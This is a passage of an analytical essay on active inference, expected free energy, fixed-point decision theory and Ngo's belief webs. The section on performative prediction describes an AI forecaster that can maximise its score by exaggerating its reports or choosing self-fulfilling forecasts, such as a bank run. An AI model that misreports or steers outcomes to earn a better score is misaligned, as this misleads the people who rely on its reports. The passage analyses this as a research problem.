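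The agent also has to know what each action causes. The paper assumes for simplicity that the agent has already learned this. The predictions for whole plans depend on the same kind of knowledge. An agent misled by the heater records could compute every $G$ correctly from its model and still rank the plans in the wrong order.

The agent can give a definite score even to a plan it is very unlikely to follow. It first predicts the plan's outcomes from its model of how states change under each action, and only then calculates how probable the plan is. It never has to divide by that probability, because the model treats the plan as a variable with no causes.

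### Beliefs about later beliefs

Suppose one of two cupboards contains food, a label in the next room states which, and the agent may open only one cupboard. So far, a plan has meant a fixed sequence of actions, such as reading the label and then opening the left-hand cupboard. That sequence feeds the agent half the time, as does reading the label and then opening the right-hand cupboard. With the preferences from the earlier example, each has a risk of 0.51 at the second step, the same as if the agent had never read the label. In practice the agent would read the label and open the cupboard it named, which guarantees a meal and lowers the risk to 0.105, but a fixed sequence cannot express a choice that depends on the label.

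Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, have the agent ask a more complicated question: "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that". The agent imagines an action, then each observation that might follow, then how it would revise its beliefs after that observation, and then what it would do next. The score becomes recursive. If $u_\tau$ is the action at time $\tau$,

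$$G(o_\tau, u_\tau) = \text{risk} + \text{ambiguity} + E\big[\,G(o_{\tau+1}, u_{\tau+1})\,\big]$$

The risk and ambiguity terms apply to the next step, and the last term averages over the observations that might follow and the actions the agent would then probably take. According to *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026), earlier work proved that this scheme finds an optimal strategy over any finite number of steps, while the standard scheme does so only when planning a single step. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the search to a second agent, alternating between what each agent might do and observe.

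With four actions and two possible observations at each step, five steps already produce 32,768 branches. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues therefore stop following a branch when its action or observation has a probability below one in sixteen. This saves a lot of computation, but if an action looks bad enough at first, the agent drops it before discovering where it leads.

Their first simulation puts a rat in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains a reward and another a shock, and a cue in the third shows which is which with 95% reliability. The rat has 32 trials of two moves each, and after the first couple of trials the reward is always on the left. A rat that used the recursive score and planned two moves ahead visited the cue until trial 16, when it began going straight to the reward. A rat that looked only one move ahead was less confident but switched sooner, at trial 10. Planning further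 ahead became an advantage when the researchers made the cue mildly unpleasant. The two-move rat still went to it and switched at trial 12. The one-move rat stayed in the centre throughout, so it received no shocks or rewards.

The one-move rat in this comparison doesn't consider its later beliefs, but it also looks only one move ahead, and that alone could explain why it stayed where it was. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, ran a more direct test of the difference between fixed plans and the ability to react. In their maze, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.33 or try for a reward of 1 by reaching the correct one of two goals, and it loses 1 if it ends up in the wrong place. A cue reveals the correct goal. But when the agent leaves the cue, it lands in one of five places at random, and the move that reaches the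 goal depends on where it landed, so a plan fixed in advance can't specify that move.

Over 200 episodes, the agent that used sophisticated inference always visited the cue and succeeded in 94% of episodes. The agent that scored fixed plans visited the cue in only 66% and succeeded in 61%. It undervalued the cue because it could not represent how it would later react to wherever it landed. An agent like this needs to compare plans and also to make conditional claims about what it would do in situations that may never arise.

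Friston, Da Costa and colleagues also had a rat cross an eight-by-eight grid towards the centre, with mild shocks on some squares. When it planned one or three moves ahead, it got stuck behind a barrier of shocks near its target, because every way round began by moving away from the target. With four moves, it found the shortest route. The mountain car made the same kind of detour without comparing plans, but it would need retraining to park elsewhere. Changing the rat's preferences is enough to send it to a different square. This flexibility is the best reason to think that comparing plans improves what an agent can do.

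In the same grid, the information term led the rat to explore. When the researchers removed the rat's preferences for a location and its knowledge of the shocks, a rat that used $G$ visited nearly every square in 64 moves. A rat that considered only its expected preferences went back to its starting square after the first move and stayed there.

### Which organisms compare plans

A bacterium can swim towards food by changing direction less often while the concentration around it is rising, without having to imagine swimming anywhere else. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From Allostatic Agents to Counterfactual Cognisers*, argue that such adaptive behaviour falls short of cognition. They propose that cognition begins when an organism can detach from the present and infer what it would encounter if it acted in various ways. Their proposal allows that the reflex account may be right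 about the bacterium and the human knee-jerk. It also counts against the claim that *every* self-evidencing agent must compare plans, since the bacterium is self-evidencing too on Hohwy's own principle.

Anil Seth argues that perception itself involves counterfactuals. In *A Predictive Processing Theory of Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2014), he proposes that a tomato looks like a solid object with a back, even though only its front is visible, because the brain's model predicts how the view would change if the person moved. He argues that a rich set of such predictions makes the object seem really present. He suggests that the colours some people with synaesthesia experience when they read letters lack this presence because few such predictions go with them. If he is right, the brain constantly uses knowledge of what its movements would cause. But it does not need to rank these movements,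 so his theory only indirectly supports the view that action requires comparison.

Neurons in a dish are a harder case. Kagan and colleagues (2022) connected cultures of neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The cells received predictable electrical stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and unpredictable stimulation when it missed. The researchers reported that the cultures' play improved within five minutes.

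Friston and colleagues (2023) simulated these experiments in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* and distinguished three kinds of agent. A reactive agent responds to its situation without modelling the consequences of its actions. A sentient agent, in their technical sense, predicts those consequences and acts on expected free energy. An intentional agent also has a preferred end state, and works backwards from it to rule out actions that would make it unreachable. They tested this backward reasoning on grid navigation and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and found that it quickly produced efficient behaviour.

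A simulated planner that plays like the cultures doesn't show that the cultures plan. A rule that strengthened whatever activity came before predictable stimulation might also improve their play, without any predictions about alternatives. Separating the two explanations would require a task in which past success is a poor guide, such as a game whose goal changes after training.

Learning from experience can replace some planning in artificial agents too. Paul, Isomura and Razi (2024), in *On Predictive Planning and Counterfactual Learning in Active Inference*, compared an agent that scores future actions with one that adjusts its responses after seeing how things turned out. They proposed combining the two methods because planning takes more computation and learning takes more experience. They call the second method counterfactual because it reassesses past decisions. When choosing, though,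 the trained agent can simply respond to its situation, which is close to what the reflex account describes.

### Does the score follow from free energy?

With expected free energy, the theory has two quantities to minimise, as *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) points out. Supporters have often presented $G$ as what variational free energy becomes when the observations lie in the future. Millidge and colleagues disagree. They extend variational free energy into the future by averaging it over predicted observations, and get a different quantity, which they call the free energy of the future:

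$$\text{FEF}(\pi) = E_{Q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\log Q(s \mid o,\pi) - \log \tilde{P}(o,s)\big]$$

$$G(\pi) = E_{Q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\log Q(s \mid \pi) - \log \tilde{P}(o,s)\big]$$

Here $\tilde{P}(o,s)$ is a version of the generative model with the preferences built in. The two quantities differ only in their first term. The free energy of the future, like variational free energy, uses the belief the agent would hold after the observation, whereas $G$ uses the belief it would hold before. Subtracting one from the other shows that $G$ is the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain.

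So the curiosity that supporters value comes from this substitution. Variational free energy includes a penalty for moving a belief away from its prior. The free energy of the future keeps this penalty, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the quantity discourages exploration. In the feeding example, the free energy of the future equals the column for minus expected log preference, so the agent would choose the certain meal.

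*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) also tests whether $G$ is a bound on the surprise of future observations. A free energy of the future should be one, because variational free energy is useful as a bound on surprise. In the feeding example, the expected surprise relative to the preferences under plan A is 0.545, but $G$ is only 0.044, so $G$ cannot be an upper bound on it.

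Millidge and colleagues propose starting instead from the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it wants, taking observations and hidden states jointly. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) uses this divergence to set the probabilities of plans. The divergence has a clear meaning and still encourages exploration, but the approach starts from the aim of matching a preferred future without deriving that aim from anything more basic.

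Champion, Bowman and colleagues identify a related gap in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. Researchers write $G$ in four ways, and the paper looks for one definition that yields them all. The definition given earlier, risk over observations plus ambiguity, yields all four under one extra assumption, but they found no rigorous justification for starting from that definition. Risk over hidden states plus ambiguity has a justification but yields only two.

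The extra assumption also limits what an agent can want, because the preferred observations must be those that the preferred states would produce through the agent's actual senses. The agent in the earlier example has skin that senses the room's warmth correctly 80% of the time. Even if it preferred a warm room with certainty, it would feel warm only 80% of the time, so no preference about rooms is compatible with a preference of 0.9 for feeling warm.

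Champion and colleagues also argue, more importantly for self-evidencing, that the preference distribution isn't part of the generative model, although some earlier work equated preferences with the model's evidence. Someone stranded in the cold may think rescue very unlikely but want it very much. If rescuers arrive, the observation fits the person's preferences but counts against their predictions. If preferences and predictions are separate, getting what one wants is no longer automatically evidence for one's model of the world, and "self-evidencing" describes planned action only in a looser sense.

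One reply appeals to the physics behind the theory. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces the form of $G$ to a version of the free energy principle that describes whole paths through time. Champion and colleagues discuss an attempt to use the principle to unify the forms of $G$, and note that it concerns systems without random fluctuations. That is a demanding condition for an account of animals.

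Nuijten and colleagues reply differently, treating planning as ordinary variational inference. They add "epistemic priors" to the generative model. These raise the probability of plans that keep many future states open, of states that produce clear observations, and of observations from which the agent would learn about its model. Minimising variational free energy in the enlarged model then minimises the average of $G$ plus a penalty for changing beliefs. An earlier paper with the same title (2025) claimed that this restores the theory's alignment with the free energy principle.

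The mathematics shows that $G$ can be written as part of a variational free energy, but not that a free-energy minimiser must have the priors this requires. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed these priors to produce this result. Unusually, the priors also depend on the beliefs the agent ends up with, so the agent has to find a fixed point where its beliefs and priors agree. In the paper's tests, a standard optimisation method reliably found one.

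Their experiments support part of the objection they set out to answer. In a T-maze with a perfectly reliable cue, an agent that minimised free energy with preferences but without the epistemic priors never visited the cue in 200 episodes. It found the reward 48% of the time, about as often as by guessing. With the epistemic priors, it visited the cue and found the reward every time. The priors made less difference in a task where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, which it could discover by moving around. The agent with the epistemic priors succeeded in 89% of episodes, as did an agent without them that had a correction for the randomness of its world.

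The dispute is over how much the prospect of learning should improve a plan's score. The agent must compare plans under any of the proposed scores, because each score depends on what the agent would observe if it followed the plan. An agent that chose plans by the free energy of the future would explore less than one that chose by $G$, but it would still need predictions for the plans it rejected.

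## The view that actions are beliefs that make themselves true

Reflexes would fulfil either prediction, the coffee cup or the keyboard, so the person can't choose between them by accuracy and may as well make the one that leads to the better result. Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) builds a general account of choice on this freedom to choose between predictions. As in active inference, the body responds to the agent's beliefs about what the body will do, but FixDT keeps what the agent wants separate from what it believes.

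### One event, three accurate forecasts

The same freedom exists wherever people react to a forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability $p$, the actual probability of a run becomes

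$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

If the newspaper publishes 30%, the actual probability is about 25%, and if it publishes 70%, about 72%. The published and actual probabilities are equal only at the fixed points of $f$, which are 10%, 60% and 90%, where one of the brackets is zero. The newspaper could honestly publish any of these, but the bank's customers would much prefer 10%.

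The LessWrong forum's reference page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls a prophecy self-fulfilling if making it raises the chance that it comes true, and self-refuting if making it lowers that chance. A radio warning about a traffic jam can be self-refuting, because drivers who hear it take another road. If the station based each morning's forecast on the previous day's traffic, it would keep being wrong, because a jam warning would clear the road and the next day's forecast of a clear road would cause a jam.

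In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), characters argue over whether a powerful prediction machine would come to choose predictions that make themselves true. A mathematician doubts that it would reliably find them, since a learning procedure might cycle, as the radio station does, or never settle. John Maxwell's reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), raises the possibility that the machine's model of the world might include a machine called Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions. If the machine didn't recognise this as itself, it could not choose self-fulfilling predictions on purpose.

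### Two constraints on belief

*FixDT* (Demski, 2023) describes an agent that picks self-fulfilling predictions on purpose. Demski credits the name to Scott Garrabrant and the ideas, in rough order of priority, to Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, himself, Daniel Hermann, TJ, Sahil and Martin Soto. He wrote the post at TJ's request, to "offset" not engaging more with active inference.

A FixDT agent doesn't start with a probability distribution. It starts with a map $f$, which takes any distribution $p$ that the agent might adopt and returns the distribution that would be accurate if it did. (Demski calls the map itself the agent's "belief", which is confusing when the agent also believes $p$.) The agent then settles on a $p$ that meets two constraints. The epistemic constraint is that $p$ must be a fixed point, so that adopting it doesn't make it false. The instrumental constraint is that $p$ must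 have the highest expected utility of all the fixed points:

$$p^* = \underset{p \,:\, f(p)=p}{\arg\max}\; E_p[U]$$

In the bank example, the epistemic constraint leaves 10%, 60% and 90%, and the instrumental constraint selects 10%. An agent that thinks its beliefs have no effect on the world has a constant map, which returns the same distribution whatever belief the agent adopts. That map has only one fixed point, so the agent has no choice to make.

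Some maps have no fixed point. Let $X$ be the statement "the agent gives $X$ a probability below one half". If the agent gives $X$ a probability of 0.4, $X$ is true and 0.4 is too low. If it gives 0.5 or more, $X$ is false and the probability is too high. Demski rules out such cases by requiring $f$ to be continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one fixed point, given some technical conditions on the set of distributions. For a single probability, the graph of $f$ is a continuous curve that starts at or above the diagonal and ends at or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used the theorem to argue that a social scientist can publish a forecast that stays correct after the public reacts to it.

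Demski admits that continuity may look arbitrary, since the true response to a belief could jump. He defends it by arguing that $f$ represents the agent's own understanding, and that an agent's knowledge of itself has limits. For the statement $X$, a continuous map falls steeply from 1 to 0 near one half instead of jumping, so it crosses the diagonal.

An agent can also average several maps, as it might average forecasts. Suppose one map encodes only that an event has a probability of one in five, and another encodes only that a second event happens exactly when the first does. Any weighted average of the two has fixed points only where both events have a probability of one in five. The agent can therefore combine pieces of knowledge that are each incomplete. The weights can change as the agent learns.

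### Why rewarding accuracy is not enough

Proper scoring rules are formulas that give forecasters the best expected score for reporting their real beliefs. This works when the forecast can't influence the outcome. In *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022) showed that when the forecast can influence the outcome, a forecaster who maximizes their expected score may not meet the epistemic constraint.

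Take an event whose probability rises by a quarter of a point for every point added to the forecast, with a single fixed point at 60%. Under the quadratic rule, the score is one minus the squared error. A forecaster who wants the highest expected score reports 65%, although the actual probability is then only 61.25%. Exaggerating costs some accuracy, but it also moves the event away from even odds and makes it easier to predict. (The gain here is tiny, from 0.7600 to about 0.7613, but a forecaster who only maximises the score will take it.)

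Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld explain the incentive with a betting market. Suppose a trader has bought many contracts that each pay one dollar if a certain candidate wins. If buying one more at a slightly inflated price makes the candidate more likely to win, the trader may accept a loss on that contract because the purchase makes all the others more valuable. The final price is then higher than the probability the trader assigns to the candidate winning.

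Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general, because every strictly proper rule has a case like the one above, with a single fixed point that doesn't earn the best score. Oesterheld and colleagues add that if $f$ is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-scoring forecast will almost never be a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero or one. For events with two outcomes, one can design a rule that keeps the error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast influences the event. But such a rule might have to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can keep the error arbitrarily small.

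This bears on self-evidencing because under the logarithmic rule, which is also standard, a forecaster's score is minus the surprise. If the newspaper chose its forecast to minimise expected surprise, taking its readers' reactions into account, it would announce a probability of about 97% for a run, and the actual probability would then be about 94%. Its expected surprise would be lower (0.25) than if it honestly published 10% or 90% (0.33), because a bank that almost certainly fails is easy to predict. An active inference agent avoids this only if its prior preference gives bank runs a low probability, so that they count as surprising however well the agent foresaw them.

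The size of the errors in practice is uncertain. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear maps with five outcomes and found that the best-scoring forecast under the quadratic rule was on average 0.10 away from the actual distribution. These are toy cases, and a forecaster with little influence has little to gain by exaggerating.

Other procedures do lead to fixed points. A forecaster can take the world's latest response as given, adjust the forecast to match it, observe the new response and adjust again. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study predictors that improve a prediction without counting its effect on the world. In the bank example, a newspaper that started just below 60% and kept adjusting would move down to 10%, while one that started just above would move up to 90%. Its final forecast would be accurate in either case, but its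 starting forecast would determine how likely the bank was to fail. FixDT adds the instrumental constraint so that the agent chooses between such outcomes.

### A motor wired to a belief

So far the agent chooses only what to believe. Demski lets it act without a second decision, in which it would use its chosen probabilities to pick an action, by connecting the robot's motor to the robot's belief about the motor. The motor might run with exactly the probability that the robot gives to its running, or it might start whenever that probability passes a threshold. In either case, believing the motor will run is a fixed point, and so is believing that it won't.

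Suppose a robot with a low battery can drive to its charger, for a utility of 10, or stay where it is, for a utility of 2. If the motor makes the robot drive with whatever probability the robot believes it will, then every probability $x$ of driving is a fixed point, with an expected utility of $10x + 2(1-x)$. This is highest when $x$ is 1, so the robot settles on the belief that it will drive, and the motor takes it to the charger. The robot has chosen only a belief, but it ends up doing what standard decision theory recommends.

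On this view, actions are not a special category. An actuator is any part of the world that responds to the agent's probabilities, and it need not be a limb. Demski sees no difference in kind between his fingers, which type what he expects them to type, and a general's troops, who go where the general expects them to go. Lying awake because one expects to is another case, though an unwelcome one. The theory also explains why someone might predict that they will reach for the coffee cup and not the keys, because both predictions are fixed points and the cup is the better one.

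An agent that believes another agent's probability of cooperating is tied to its own can select a fixed point at which both are likely to cooperate. Demski considers this little better than what evidential decision theory already offers, and he knows of no account of how agents would learn to cooperate in this way.

### Beliefs that attract and beliefs that repel

The robot in the example already knew how its motor was wired. Demski wants it to find this out for itself, and whether it can do so depends on how the motor responds to beliefs that are slightly off. In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, gives two possible response curves. If $x$ is the robot's probability that the motor will run, the motor might actually run with probability

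$$f(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt[3]{2x-1} \qquad\text{or}\qquad f(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2x-1)^3$$

Both curves have fixed points at 0, one half and 1. The difference appears when the robot starts near a fixed point and repeatedly replaces its belief with the motor's actual probability of running:

| Step | Cube root, from 0.6 | Cube root, from 0.9 | Cube, from 0.6 | Cube, from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
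| 0 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.792 | 0.964 | 0.504 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 0.918 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

The cube-root motor exaggerates the robot's leanings, so its belief moves away from one half and towards "on" or "off". The cubic motor weakens them, so even the slightest doubt moves the belief towards one half. Complete certainty that the motor will run still makes it run, but the robot could control this motor only by being perfectly certain.

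### What the agent cannot learn

To study learning, Demski supposes that a true map gives the world's actual response to each belief. The agent doesn't know this map, so it averages several hypotheses about it, settles on a fixed point of the average, and observes what happens. It then gives more weight to the hypotheses that had pushed its probability in the right direction. For example, if the agent gave an event a probability of one half and the event didn't happen, a hypothesis that favoured one third gains weight. This resembles a logical inductor, an idealised reasoner whose probabilities are market prices set by competing traders. Even in the easiest case, where the true map is among the hypotheses from the start, the agent may never discover it.

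A problem arises when a hypothesis removes a good fixed point. Suppose the robot has the cube-root motor and would benefit from running it. It gives equal weight to two hypotheses, the true map and a false one that halves the probability that the motor will run. Certainty that the motor will run is then no longer a fixed point, because the true map returns 1 and the false one returns 0.5, which average to 0.75. The only fixed point left is 0, so the robot believes that the motor will stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this correctly, so neither loses weight, and the motor stays off indefinitely.

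The false hypothesis can trap the robot only if it starts with a large share of the weight, more than 40% in this example. If the true map has 80%, the best fixed point is about 0.83, and the motor then runs 94% of the time. The true map predicted 94% and the false one 42%, so the false one soon loses weight as evidence comes in.

An ordinary learner could escape by occasionally trying the motor. A FixDT robot can't, because the motor runs only if the robot assigns some probability to its running, and at equal weights every probability above zero is inaccurate according to the robot's map. To explore, the robot would have to adopt a belief it considers false, which the epistemic constraint forbids. Demski compares the trap to a known weakness of markets that guide decisions, where a bet against an action can prevent the action, so the bet is never tested.

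Demski is more hopeful about attracting fixed points. If the robot with the cube-root motor assigns probability 0.9 to the motor running, the motor runs 96% of the time, so hypotheses that pushed the belief upwards gain weight and the robot moves closer to full control. With the cubic motor, the same belief makes the motor run only 76% of the time, and those hypotheses lose weight. He therefore expects that agents can learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones. He calls this a potentially big disappointment, because the attracting points may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful. He stresses that these are reasons for pessimism, not a proof.

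Kosoy doesn't see what is so bad about settling for the attracting points. She supports this with a sketch of an agent that watches two switches, $A$ and $B$. The agent controls one of them but doesn't know which, and the other behaves like a fair coin. It starts with equal weight on the two hypotheses, and the switch it controls responds to its belief along the cube-root curve. Under the combined map, the attracting beliefs about each switch are 0.68 and 0.32. If the agent picks 0.68 for "up" on both switches and really controls $A$, then $A$ goes up 85% of the time and $B$ half the time. If it held those beliefs for ten rounds, and $A$ went up nine times and $B$ five, the evidence would favour control of $A$ by more than a thousand to one. As that hypothesis gains weight, the attracting beliefs about $A$ move towards 0 and 1, and the agent gains nearly full control of the switch. With the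 cubic curve, the combined map has only one fixed point, at one half, so the agent would have no alternatives to choose between.

Kosoy's sketch shows how an agent could discover which parts of the world respond to it without being told what its actuators are, which is a large part of what Demski wanted. But neither of her hypotheses pulls the agent towards a bad outcome. In the trap described earlier, "on" was an attracting point of the true map, but the robot never found it because its beliefs never came close enough for the attraction to show. Restricting the agent to attracting points helps it learn from the beliefs it adopts, but doesn't guarantee that any of them will be good.

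### Borrowing optimism from active inference

Active inference agents start with beliefs that are biased towards success, which might keep good fixed points reachable. Demski considers two ways of adding such a bias to FixDT.

One is to build it into the actuator. A motor that just copies the robot's probability is hard to learn about, because every belief is a fixed point and none is an attractor. Suppose instead that whenever running is the better option, the motor adds a fifth of the gap between the robot's probability and 1, so that a belief of 0.5 makes it run 60% of the time. If the robot corrects its belief to 0.6, the motor runs 68% of the time, and so on toward 1, which is now the only fixed point. The robot can no longer learn to hold the motor at some worse setting, but Demski doesn't count that as a loss.

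Demski objects that the actuator would need information about which option is better. If the motor switches on a heater, a bias towards "on" helps in winter but does harm in summer. To have the right bias all year, the motor would need information about the temperature, the agent's preferences and the heater's effects. Demski calls this "actuator decision theory". An actuator with all that information might as well make the best decision itself, and the agent would then be using classical decision theory again, carried out in the motor.

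If one option is always better, an engineer or evolution can set the bias toward it in advance, as with the thermostat's gain. If the better option varies, something still has to work out which one it is, even if that happens in the actuator.

The other way is to bias the agent's reported probabilities. Demski imagines a news network whose reports about failing banks affect how many of them suffer runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network predicts, so its honest reporters keep raising their numbers. If they start by forecasting 100 runs and then always repeat the previous week's total, their forecast reaches 163 after ten weeks. The executives tell them to publish 10% less than their honest estimate. If the public reacts to the published figure as before, the published forecast falls from 100 to 57 after ten weeks.

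Demski objects that the published figures are no longer probabilities in any useful sense, since the network has given up the accuracy that was the reason for using probabilities. He adds that viewers may notice the bias and add the 10% back before they react, which would make the numbers climb again. He concludes that the method will work in some cases and fail in many others.

His second complaint has more force for a news network than for a body. Viewers can learn to discount a biased forecast, but the reflex loop that moves an arm responds to the brain's prediction without assessing its reliability, and it can work for a lifetime without correcting for optimism. The first complaint applies to both, since the reflex account also requires a false belief. FixDT avoids that problem as long as the agent keeps to fixed points, because the belief that the arm will move is true if holding it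 makes the arm move.

At the end of the post, Demski suggests a less crude method, in which one of the competing hypotheses pushes the agent's probabilities towards success. The hypotheses would then express values as well as information. In *Agents as webs of beliefs* (2026), Richard Ngo keeps the idea that actions are self-fulfilling beliefs, but objects that a FixDT agent must find every fixed point before it can act.

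### Counterfactuals about beliefs

A FixDT agent compares several beliefs and adopts one, so it needs counterfactuals at least in the weak sense of considering alternatives. It also needs to know what would happen under beliefs that the epistemic constraint forbids it to adopt. For example, the newspaper's map gives the probability of a run if the newspaper published 11%, even though the constraint rules out 11% because it isn't a fixed point. Without such values, the newspaper couldn't tell that 10% is an attracting fixed point.

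It is less clear whether $f$ has to describe causes. Demski introduces it as a "(causal?) story" about what happens if the agent believes $p$. He later offers two readings of the true map. It could be a calibration curve, like a record showing that events a forecaster gives a 90% chance happen 80% of the time. It could also describe the causal effect of the agent's probabilities on the world, which he thinks causal decision theorists may prefer. He calls the notion of a true map "metaphysically questionable" but thinks it makes sense in practice.

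The two readings can lead to different forecasts. Suppose nobody reads the newspaper, but its reporters sometimes hear rumours. In weeks with rumours they publish 90%, and the bank suffers a run nine times in ten. In quiet weeks they publish 10%, and it suffers a run one time in ten. The records fit a map with fixed points at 10% and 90%. If the newspaper mistook this map for the effect of its forecasts, it would decide to publish 10% every week, and in weeks with rumours that would be far too low. This is the same mistake the agent made when it learned from the heater records. The calibration reading is therefore safe only if the records come from weeks in which the forecast varied independently of the rumours. With such records, the map would also measure the forecast's effect.

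One advantage of FixDT over dividing probabilities is that the agent has a defined expectation even for an excluded action, because $f$ is defined for every belief, including the belief that the agent will take that action. But that expectation can be wrong. The trapped robot was wrong about what would happen if it believed the motor would run, and it never found out because it never held that belief.

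FixDT also assumes that the world responds to the agent's probabilities, so there must be a fact about which physical states count as those probabilities. For a motor, the wiring determines which states these are. It isn't obvious whether viewers who correct for a network's bias respond to the published figure or to the estimate behind it, and the two would give different maps. The world might even respond to the map itself, as when rivals study how someone makes decisions as well as what that person currently believes. The agent would then need another map, from maps to outcomes, and Demski lists this regress among the problems that still need work.

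## The view that goals are beliefs raised above the evidence

In *Agents as webs of beliefs* (June 2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo keeps the self-fulfilling actions of *FixDT* but drops its search for the best fixed point. He starts instead from the idea in active inference that a goal is a belief held at a higher probability than the evidence supports. If a runner expects to win a race, and their belief about whether they will train is the easiest one to change to fit, they come to expect to train, and so they do. The runner never compares training with not training. The difficulty is that other beliefs might change instead.

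### Beliefs that agree with their neighbours

Active inference gives an agent one probability distribution over everything, so its beliefs cannot contradict each other. Ngo thinks real agents are instead "belief webs", in which each belief roughly agrees with those close to it but distant parts may conflict. A person might plan a holiday for June, promise a colleague to finish a project that month, and notice the conflict only when something makes them think of both plans at once.

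Ngo's account of goals needs this tolerance of conflict. When an agent raises the probability it assigns to winning before changing anything else, its beliefs conflict, and a single distribution can't describe them. Oliver Richardson and Joseph Halpern's *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2020) introduces a representation that can. A Bayesian network, the more usual diagram of probabilities, always describes a consistent distribution, so someone with conflicting information has to resolve the conflict before drawing the network. In one of the paper's examples, a person's beliefs about a gun law may conflict because she has confused two definitions of "gun". Forcing the numbers to agree would erase her original beliefs. If she can represent the conflict, she can notice it and look up the law.

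Another reason to work locally is that measuring the total inconsistency of such a graph is often intractable, as *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, including Richardson, 2026) notes. Its algorithm attends to part of the graph at a time and changes only the beliefs it is allowed to control. On random graphs of four to seven variables, attending to everything at once removed 99% of the inconsistency on average, and so did attending only to the links around one randomly chosen variable. Attending to a random half of the links removed 72%. These graphs are tiny, and the paper warns that repairing one conflict can create others outside the part being examined. It also notes that an agent could remove every conflict by making all its beliefs uniform, so consistent beliefs are not necessarily accurate.

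Ngo thinks a web should also be able to contain beliefs about its own beliefs. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to sentences such as "if I believe X, then X will come true", and an agent could use these to find out which of its beliefs work as actions.

He also uses the idea to explain procrastination. People can judge that an action is best and still not expect to take it, because habit and their sense of identity also affect the prediction. In his example, a former alcoholic builds a strong identity as a sober person, which makes the prediction of staying sober hard to change.

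### Raising the chance of a win

Ngo tests the active inference version of a goal on a runner with a race next month. The runner thinks they would win with probability 0.36 if they trained and 0.04 if they didn't. If $x$ is their probability of training,

$$P(\text{win}) = 0.36x + 0.04(1-x) = 0.04 + 0.32x$$

At first $x$ is 0.25, so the probability of winning is 0.12. Ngo treats $x$ as an action, so whatever value the runner believes is also the real probability that they train. The runner then adopts winning as a goal by raising P(win) to 0.28. If the two conditional probabilities stay fixed, $x$ has to rise to 0.75. The runner is now three times as likely to train, which makes the belief in a 28% chance of winning accurate.

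Ngo has two objections. First, a runner who wants to win should train with certainty, and there is no reason to choose 0.75. Second, the goal might be set too high. Even training with certainty gives only a 0.36 chance of winning, so if the runner raises P(win) to 0.5, no value of $x$ makes their beliefs consistent. Some other belief has to become false, and the error can spread through their web of beliefs.

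The runner's 0.75 probability of training comes from the arbitrary choice of 0.28 as the target. Ngo attributes it to the runner's initial probability of 0.25, which isn't quite right, because a target of 0.28 gives 0.75 from any starting point. A target of exactly 0.36 would make the runner certain to train, but to choose it the runner would have to know that 0.36 is the best chance available, and would then already know which option provides it.

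Current active inference models can avoid both objections by keeping the preference separate from the predictions and using it to score plans. If the preference distribution assigns winning a probability of 0.999, the expected free energy is 3.77 for training and 6.46 for not training, and with a precision of 1 the agent trains with probability 94%. A higher precision brings this closer to certainty. The preference is unattainable, but it does not change the predicted 0.36 probability of winning after training. However, this agent compares its plans, which Ngo wanted to avoid. Ngo says he remains confused about the full formalism.

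### What ordinary updating would do

Ngo holds the two conditional probabilities fixed. The usual rule for a changed probability, proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, instead multiplies the probability of every outcome in which the event happens by one factor, and the probability of every outcome in which it doesn't by another. Ngo doesn't make this comparison. The runner starts with a 0.09 probability of training and winning, and a 0.16 probability of training and losing. When P(win) rises from 0.12 to 0.28, Jeffrey's rule changes the first to 0.21 and the second to about 0.13, so the probability of training becomes 0.34.

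| Belief | Before | Conditionals held fixed | Jeffrey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(win) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| P(train) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| P(win given training) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| P(win given no training) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Real chance of winning | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Under Jeffrey's rule, the runner trains only slightly more than before and greatly overrates what training achieves. They believe their chance is 28%, when it is actually 15%.

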